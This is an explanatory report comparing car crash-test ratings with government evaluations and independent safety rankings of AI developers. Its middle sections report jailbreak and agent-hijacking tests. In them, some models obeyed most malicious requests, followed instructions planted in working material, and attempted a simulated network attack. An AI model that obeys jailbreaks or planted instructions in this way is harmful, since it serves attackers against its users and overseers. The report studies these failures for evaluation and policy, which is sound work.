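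Car executives had told Jack Gillis, a young NHTSA employee, that safety didn't sell. He ran focus groups and found that buyers ignored safety because they wrongly believed the government kept unsafe cars off the market and all cars were equally safe. His *Car Book* gave each tested car a pass or a fail, and most failed. Hundreds of thousands of people asked for a copy. Ronald Reagan's appointee at NHTSA later stopped publication. Gillis collected the test results, which were public, left the agency and published the book himself.

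A car that failed the program's 35-mile-per-hour test could stay on sale, so the program was soft law. But it supplemented a mandatory 30-mile-per-hour standard that every car still had to meet.

### How a car earns its stars

*Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the testing works. NHTSA picks models that it expects to sell well or that have new structures or safety equipment. It buys the basic version from ordinary dealers, so the manufacturer cannot supply a specially prepared car. In the frontal test, a contractor tows the car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so this crash releases 36 percent more energy than one at 30 miles per hour.

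Sensors in the dummies measure the forces on the head and chest. NHTSA converts these into a probability of serious injury, and more stars mean a lower probability. Frontal ratings are comparable only between cars of the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds, because hitting the barrier is like hitting an identical car. If a five-star small car collides with a five-star pickup, the small car may protect its driver much less well. In fiscal year 2004 the program ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million.

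Europe's version, Euro NCAP, gives each car zero to five stars. A zero-star car meets the legal standards but lacks important modern safety technology. Since 2026 the assessment has covered driver assistance, crash avoidance, protection in a crash, and help for rescuers afterward. Until 2025 a car's weakest area limited its overall rating, so a manufacturer could not make up for neglecting one area by excelling in another. NHTSA officials told GAO in 2005 that they avoided a combined score for a similar reason, because a good frontal result could hide a bad side result.

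### Do better-rated cars protect people?

Studies of real crashes suggest that cars with higher safety ratings protect drivers better from death and serious injury. *Vehicle Safety Labelling Schemes for Consumers*, by Paine, Paine and Truong (2026), cites research from several regions in which drivers of five-star cars had about half the risk of death or serious injury faced by drivers of cars with one star or none. Claes Tingvall and Anders Lie found that Euro NCAP ratings predicted severe and fatal injuries but not minor ones, according to *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity*.

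The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that American car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and rates cars from Good to Poor. In head-on crashes between cars it had rated, the odds of the driver dying were about 74 percent lower in a Good car than in a Poor one, according to *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 28 to 91 percent. In two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the difference was 34 percent and not statistically significant.

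These findings show that the ratings contain useful information, but not that publishing them made cars safer, because new technology and stricter laws were improving cars over the same decades. There is some evidence that manufacturers responded to the ratings. The average rating for the driver in NHTSA's frontal test had reached about 4.6 stars by 2004, and carmakers told GAO that the results had become an important marketing tool. Gordon reports that in Latin America, where safety laws are generally weak, the best-selling Chevrolet Onix went from zero stars to five in less than a decade. The Onix is only one car, but regulation is less likely to explain its improvement than it would be in Europe.

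### When almost every car scores well

More than 95 percent of NHTSA's crash tests in 2004 resulted in four or five stars. The Insurance Institute gave 27 vehicles its lowest rating for side crashes, but GAO found that NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars. The institute used a taller barrier than NHTSA's, shaped like the front of a sport utility vehicle, and counted head injuries, which NHTSA's side rating left out.

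By the 2020 model year, 73 percent of the 353 cars that NHTSA listed had five stars, and all the rest had four except one Ford van. Lee Vinsel, a historian of car regulation, told Gordon that manufacturers know exactly what the tests require and "design to the test." Buyers could no longer tell the cars apart by their ratings, and manufacturers had little to gain from further improvement. In *Automobile Safety Rating System Is Failing Consumers* (2022), the head of the National Transportation Safety Board complained that a car with no collision-prevention technology could still get top marks.

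Gordon suggests grading on a curve, so that a tenth of cars are always in the top group and a tenth in the bottom. That would restore the differences between cars' ratings, but it would also exaggerate trivial differences between the cars. A curve would be worse for AI, because some developer would get top marks even if every model on the market were dangerous.

The better remedy is to make the tests harder, which NHTSA has done slowly. In 2013 it asked for comments on an overhaul, and in 2015 it published a plan, but it missed its 2018 target. In December 2024 it decided to add four crash-avoidance technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians (Federal Register, 2025). It then delayed the change until the 2027 model year after a group representing nearly all major carmakers asked for more time (Claims Journal, 2025). In August 2026 it proposed delaying a crash-avoidance rating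 by another year and an updated overall rating by another two, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), an automated summary of the notice.

Euro NCAP revises its criteria every three years, and each rating expires after six. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told Gordon that it has succeeded largely because it is not a government program. It is a nonprofit whose members include several national transport departments but no carmakers. When GAO reviewed it, its member governments could vote on changes but not veto them.

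### From voluntary labels to compulsory ones

Safety ratings don't help buyers who never look them up. In a paper for the 2026 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, Paine and colleagues want governments to make dealers display star ratings on cars in showrooms. Where the industry resists, they would accept a voluntary scheme first, with a compulsory one as soon as possible. Their main argument is that sellers of poorly rated cars have little reason to volunteer, so labels would be missing from the cars whose buyers most need a warning.

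Australia's voluntary scheme, Stars on Cars, began in 2007 and promoted cars with four or five stars. Some brands withheld their support at first, even though they had popular, highly rated models, and the scheme ended for reasons that Paine and colleagues could not establish. Southeast Asia introduced voluntary labels in 2018 and later made them compulsory. US law requires the window sticker to show the stars of any car that NHTSA has rated. Chile is adding stars to its compulsory label. Unrated cars can still be sold there, but their labels will say "not available", so buyers will see that a rating is missing, which they cannot learn from a voluntary label.

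Paine and colleagues argue mostly from incentives and do not compare car sales or safety under the two kinds of scheme. One of them, Jessica Truong, works for Global NCAP, which promotes these ratings. The Los Angeles restaurant grades offer some independent support, since hygiene scores rose more where restaurants had to display their grades.

### Which AI models have governments compared?

CAISI has published comparisons that name AI models, but they were not designed to rank the industry by safety. America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration strategy, directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. Each of the five evaluations below therefore assesses Chinese models and uses American ones for comparison.

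| Models evaluated | Published | Main capability finding | Safeguard or security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Jailbreaking and agent hijacking |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | None; a censorship test only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier | None |
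| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | Jailbreaking, agent hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, well behind US leaders | Whether safeguards stopped cyberattack tasks |

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The American models obeyed 8 percent. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with instead of doing the user's task.

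CAISI published Kimi K2 Thinking's scores on eight capability benchmarks alongside those of named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It also measured how often the model repeated Chinese government talking points, which it did about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

### Turning many tests into one number

To sum up a model's ability in a single score, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

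p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

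CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 has a 10 percent chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 9), GPT-5.5 should have a 61 percent chance (odds of about 1.6 to 1). On an easy task that V4 solves 97 percent of the time, the same gap raises the chance only to 99.8 percent. Easy tests therefore do little to separate good models, as the old crash tests did with cars.

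The method assumes that one ability explains success on every kind of task, which is only roughly true. V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests but solved 32 percent of the cyber challenges, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. The combined score would poorly serve both a buyer who wants a mathematics tutor and an official worried about hacking.

CAISI's statement that V4 was "about 8 months" behind means that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. The figure is not an estimate of how long DeepSeek will take to match GPT-5.5.

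By choosing which tests to report, a developer can look six months more advanced. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its own set before seeing the results and included two benchmarks whose questions were not public. On one of these, which tests whether models can rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 90 and 96. DeepSeek's figures were not necessarily false, and CAISI reproduced its result on the science questions.

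### Capability is not safety

Skill at breaking into computers raises a model's capability ranking, but it should lower the model's safety ranking unless safeguards keep attackers from using it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports capability and safeguards separately. When GLM-5.2 was released, it was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without an overtly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

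CAISI tested the publicly available versions of the American models with the developers' extra filters switched on, whereas it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloaded the model might. The comparison therefore reflects how people can use each product, but does not show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully. Z.ai's own online service might have done better. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

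UK AISI took part in the evaluation of Kimi K3, which covered only cyber capabilities. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that the simulated network had no active defenders. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than the others because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

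None of these evaluations ranks AI developers in the government's own country by safety. The GLM-5.2 assessment comes closest, because its safeguard tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus. But CAISI used them as reference points for a Chinese model and did not conclude that either company was safer. The tests included no models from Google, Meta or xAI. NIST's announcement on DeepSeek reported one combined jailbreaking figure for the American models, and the text on Kimi K3 refers to the leading American models without naming them.

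### Britain's list of 42 practices

In 2023 the British government came close to grading companies by name. On October 27, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of 42 good practices in nine categories, such as protecting a model's weights from theft and reporting information about models. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request. An outside group of 15 academics and other specialists then scored the policies against the list.

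Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it. The maximum score was 84. At least two people checked every score.

| Company | Score | Main reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little on how it collects and audits training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy yet on scaling up capabilities responsibly |
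| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | No mention of risk management or model cards |
| Meta | 48% | Weak on securing model weights and preventing misuse |

These scores measure how well a company's published policy matched the list, not how safely the company behaved. Anthropic lost most of its points in one category because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data. The gap between Microsoft and OpenAI is one point out of 84, which one scorer's change of mind could erase. All six companies got full marks for conducting safety research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspect that the government had worded that practice too vaguely. No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

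The exercise was still useful as a first draft of a ranking. It was quick and cheap, and the reviewers published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores and see the effect. They also identified specific gaps that a company could fix.

### Designing a public rating

A government would first have to decide whether to rate models or companies. Model ratings would suit buyers, who choose between models, and testers could run the same tests on each one. But they would miss how a company protects its unreleased systems or uses them internally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an index that grades companies. The two kinds of rating need different evidence, and combining them could let a well-written policy offset a model's poor safety results.

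Rating a model also means choosing which version to test. NHTSA buys the basic car, and Euro NCAP sometimes gives a second rating to a car with an optional safety pack. AI testers could likewise publish one result for the version that ordinary customers get and another for the model without its filters. The second result matters most if someone might steal the model or anyone can download it.

To measure a closed model's full abilities, the government needs the developer's help. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models on versions with system-level safeguards disabled, which the public cannot get. NHTSA doesn't need this kind of help from carmakers, and CAISI didn't need it from Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 it could download. Developers of closed models now grant this access through voluntary testing agreements, and they might stop if CAISI used it to publish embarrassing scores. The government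 could limit its ratings to the versions the public can use, or Congress could make access compulsory. The rating would then no longer be purely voluntary.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent cheating but makes appeals harder. If the questions leak, a developer can train a model on them, and a high score then means little. But a company that gets a low score will want to see the questions and repeat the test. GAO reports that NHTSA has refused to let inspectors' observations change its crash scores because it wants criteria that others can repeat and substantiate. AI results are harder to repeat and substantiate. CAISI used other models to judge whether answers complied with malicious requests, and a developer could challenge those judgments. Its scores also depend on the set-up. Maths results for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. A sensible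 compromise would be to show disputed questions to an independent reviewer and publish old questions once testers have replaced them.

A government's interest in promoting its own country's AI is a harder problem. When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may well have been fair, and CAISI later credited GLM-5.2 with withstanding every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. But the Commerce Department promotes American AI and would also have to publish bad news about it, so readers would have reason to wonder which results it had held back. A rule requiring it to publish every result on a fixed date would help.

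Ratings of AI models would also go out of date faster than ratings of cars. The assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model's release, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking appeared after about five weeks. A rating program that took a decade to revise its tests, as NHTSA did, would be useless. That favors an arrangement like Euro NCAP's, in which governments contribute money and expertise but an independent body can change the tests without a formal rulemaking.

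### Would a government rating be worth having?

Supporters can point out that a government can start rating developers before legislators agree on what to ban, because a rating bans nothing. Claybrook began publishing crash results when she could not change the legal standard. Ratings may also prepare the way for rules, and Gordon notes that car rating programs have often eased the transition to regulated standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that public comparison can encourage a "race to the top" between AI companies, but they conclude from their own scores that regulation is also needed.

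A government also has advantages over a private ranker. It can use classified knowledge to test for dangerous abilities, and it may get access that developers would refuse a critic. Gillis's focus groups suggest another advantage. If people assume that the government would never allow an unsafe product on the market, a low official score corrects that mistake, which the government encourages by staying silent.

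The best argument against a safety rating is that nobody yet knows how to check it. Researchers were able to compare car crash-test scores with thousands of real road deaths. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so a five-star model might be no safer than a three-star one. Officials could test whether ratings predict smaller harms, such as successful fraud or hacking, but a rating that predicts those may be a poor guide to the worst risks. Until someone finds a better check, narrow published results, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack, are easier to defend than star ratings.

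An official rating could also reassure people too much. A zero-star car in Europe has still met legal crash standards. The American state laws on frontier models set no comparable minimum for model safety, so the government might consider the lowest-rated model dangerous but have no power to keep it off the market. Publishing that model's score would warn buyers but also show criminals which model to use.

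## How do independent rankings grade AI developers?

Private groups do most of the safety grading of AI developers, using what developers publish, what journalists uncover and what companies agree to tell them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of a ranking that began in November 2024, grades nine companies on a scale from A+ to F.

### From 37 indicators to one grade

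The institute chose companies mainly from a public leaderboard of the most capable models on April 11, 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
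| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of far more capable systems |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, pledges, incident reporting, lobbying |

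Most of the evidence came from system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that developers seldom publish, such as whistleblower policies and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company can lose credit for not responding.

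Seven reviewers, most of them professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, received the evidence on June 3. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and they graded against absolute standards, so all nine companies could have failed. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores.

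| Company | Score | Grade | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
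| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where reviewers preferred OpenAI's wider range of tests. The best grade in that domain was a C+, partly because no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without a model's help, as in the first section's hypothetical biology test.

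Since the December 2025 edition, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. These changes are hard to interpret because the institute had also added one reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both indicators belong to the current harms category, where xAI got an F after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of minors. A company's grade could have fallen because its conduct got worse or because reviewers now had to consider conduct that earlier editions had not covered separately.

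### How much depends on the weighting?

Converting Anthropic's six domain letters back into numbers gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, and rounding probably explains the difference. The institute seems to round overall scores down to the nearest letter, since 2.66 became a C+ although it is closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI's 0.65 became an F although a D- starts at 0.7. If it rounds domain scores the same way, each letter could understate the score behind it by up to 0.4 points, and Anthropic's true average could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

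Without existential safety, Anthropic's other five grades average 2.80, a B-. The finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on including that domain and counting it for a sixth of the total. The institute included it because it considers planning for existential risk a pressing need that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched could reasonably leave the domain out, while giving it as much weight as the other five combined would lower Anthropic's score to 2.05, a C. Anthropic would still rank first under almost any weighting because it led five of the six domains.

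Weighting the domains equally also affects how much each indicator counts. If a reviewer treated all the indicators within a domain alike, each of the four existential safety indicators would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information sharing indicators only 1/60. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it knows what weights they used.

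This secrecy matters most when companies' scores are close. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are higher in the sixth, yet Z.ai ranks higher by 0.01 points. If five reviewers graded a domain and one raised Alibaba Cloud's grade from a D to a D+, its domain average would rise by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. That would be enough to erase Z.ai's lead, so the order of these two companies means very little.

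A plain average also lets good results in one domain make up for bad ones in another. Euro NCAP used to limit a car's overall rating according to its weakest area. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

A grade for a single domain can also hide how a company did on a particular issue. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, also faces questions about whether its technology helped target a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he did not know how the system had been used. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work but gave the company a B- for current harms, the best grade in that domain. Because that grade also covers benchmark scores and privacy,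 a reader cannot tell how much the military work counted against the company.

The institute's written findings are less reliable than its tables. The institute writes that no company "exceeds C-" in existential safety, which is true but makes the best result sound better than it was, since the highest grade in every table is a D+. The text also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the tables correctly show a C, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

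### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only developers' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit of 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

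The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification means finding dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, if the framework does not mention it, to 100 percent, if the framework meets the highest possible standard. For example, Anthropic got 75 percent on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk because its Responsible Scaling Officer has defined duties, such as approving decisions to train or release models. Microsoft got 25 percent because it has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not clearly define the job, and eight companies got 0 percent.

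Firm promises score higher than vague ones. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications, and its score fell. Google DeepMind also lost points when it replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

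| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all 12 | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

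Cohere, which develops models for businesses, had the lowest overall score, at 8 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. To get a full score for setting a risk tolerance, a company would have to make a promise such as keeping the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance, because companies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them.

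The last column of the table combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for its risk officer and 25 percent for internal audit, an average of 50. Microsoft scored 25 and 50 on the same two criteria, an average of 37.5. A company that copied Anthropic's risk officer and Microsoft's audit would average 62.5. Across all 65 criteria, a company that copied the best practice on each would score 54 percent, three times the median.

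This is useful evidence against a developer that says stronger commitments are impractical, because some other company has already made each of them. But the evidence is weaker for 16 of the 65 criteria, where the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies outside this group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company can easily promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability if its models are nowhere near it.

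The gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt both now. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39 percent, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good ways to measure the danger from a frontier model. A low governance score is therefore easier to blame on the company than a low risk analysis score.

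Weighting matters more here than in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic beats OpenAI by one point because it leads in governance. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total, with the rest divided equally among the other categories, OpenAI would come first. If governance were left out, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 would drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

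SaferAI had already published company ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for promoting safety, like Anthropic, were far from having strong practices. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores above predate that update and apply to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They are also not comparable with SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, which considered system cards and research papers as well as frameworks.

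### Why do the rankings disagree?

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. He also ran a companion site that examined the companies' safety claims. When the Future of Life Institute published its July 2026 index, neither had been updated since September 2025, so his scores predate every model released this year. A ranking that depends on one person can go out of date when that person turns to other work.

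One ranking, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher, because Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two rankings also give credit for safety research and model cards. SaferAI's scores are therefore more useful for comparing what the companies have promised, and the other two are more useful for comparing their wider safety work.

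Agreement among these rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some sources. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of research papers for the existential safety domain. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but a document that SaferAI misread or a paper missing from AI Lab Watch's list could still affect more than one ranking.

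### What can't outsiders see?

A company may do more for safety than it publishes. For example, it might guard its models well against theft but say nothing about it, since details could help a thief. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in such protection because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they test their models for cyber risks, which does not measure protection against theft. More generally, it admits that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety or is just secretive.

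Stelling and colleagues face the same problem but defend giving low scores to secretive companies, because they chose practices that they think developers should document publicly. A detailed promise may expose a company to lawsuits, but they see that risk as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. This defense is fair if the score measures accountability, but less convincing if a customer reads the score as an estimate of how dangerous the company is.

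A company may also do less than it claims in its published documents. The institute cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised in its framework to share test results. They caught that failure because a missing document is easy to notice, but a false sentence in a published one would be much harder to spot.

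Rankings also cannot easily separate what companies do voluntarily from what governments require. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that binding Chinese rules on labeling content and reporting incidents gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. In 2026 it attributed Z.ai's rating largely to China's regulatory environment, since the company had no published framework. The same difficulty is now arising in the West, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Higher grades in future editions may therefore reflect legal requirements more than companies' desire to rank well.

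### Do the graders' opinions matter?

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), and several of the index's reviewers hold strong views on AI policy. In statements published with the index, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", and David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called their lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The report gives the panel's conclusion that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance".

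Some of these views are built into the indicators. A company can earn credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It can also earn credit if its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53. A developer that engineers its products carefully but opposes new laws would therefore lose marks. This scoring makes sense for a legislator who wants to know which companies would cooperate with oversight, but not for a customer who only wants a safe product.

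The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments, and that letting them weigh indicators as they see fit makes the grades less consistent. But it argues that this discretion lets them give more weight to whatever matters most in a particular case. It publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so readers could regrade the companies themselves, but they couldn't check how any one reviewer reached a grade.

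Reviewers with strong views about the danger of AI would probably grade every company lower, and that alone would not explain why Anthropic finished so far ahead of Mistral. But they could also favor companies whose leaders share their worries. Mistral's leaders have been the most dismissive of frontier risk, and the institute criticized them for it. Mistral's low grade also reflects its poor results on safety benchmarks and its lack of a published safety framework.

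SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of third-placed G42, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. G42 did particularly well on having a management committee for risk and on outside audits, scoring 90 percent on each. Stelling and colleagues provide a good safeguard against favoritism by publishing a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores. Anyone who suspects that they were generous to G42 can compare the wording of its framework with a rival's. But SaferAI's own researchers did the scoring, and two of them reviewed all the initial scores for consistency.

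### Do rankings reward paperwork?

Improving a policy document usually costs a company less than making a model safer, so rankings based on these documents give companies an incentive to improve the writing instead of the model. Stelling and colleagues concede much of this. Their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer could score well for setting a dangerous-capability threshold, even one so high that no model would reach it before causing harm.

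The AI Safety Index is less open to this objection because it also covers conduct. In risk assessment, reviewers look at the tests a company has run and disregard its promises. In governance, they thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it. Still, reviewers gave companies without a safety framework some credit for signing pledges, which takes very little effort. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises corporate buyers to treat the grades as a guide to how a supplier governs itself. The grades are no guarantee that a model will resist attack in a particular use, so buyers should also ask for current test results.

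Testing models directly avoids much of the paperwork problem, because a developer can't improve its results by writing better documents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores models on 17 benchmarks whose questions are private. One benchmark measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks through a model's safeguards. In November 2026 the figure was 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But these tests can't show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a dangerous release or whether employees can safely complain, so they can't replace the other kind of ranking.

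Written promises also matter more now that SB 53 lets California seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The law gives the company a reason to write "may" instead of "will", since a vague promise is harder to break. SaferAI discourages this by deducting points for vague language, but a company that cares more about fines than about its score will presumably still choose "may".

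## What does a model card tell the public, and what does it leave out?

The model cards that independent rankings rely on began as a way to tell people whether a model worked equally well for different groups (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*), a narrower purpose than warning about catastrophes. Organizations were already using models in policing, hiring and medicine, with little information about where they failed. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

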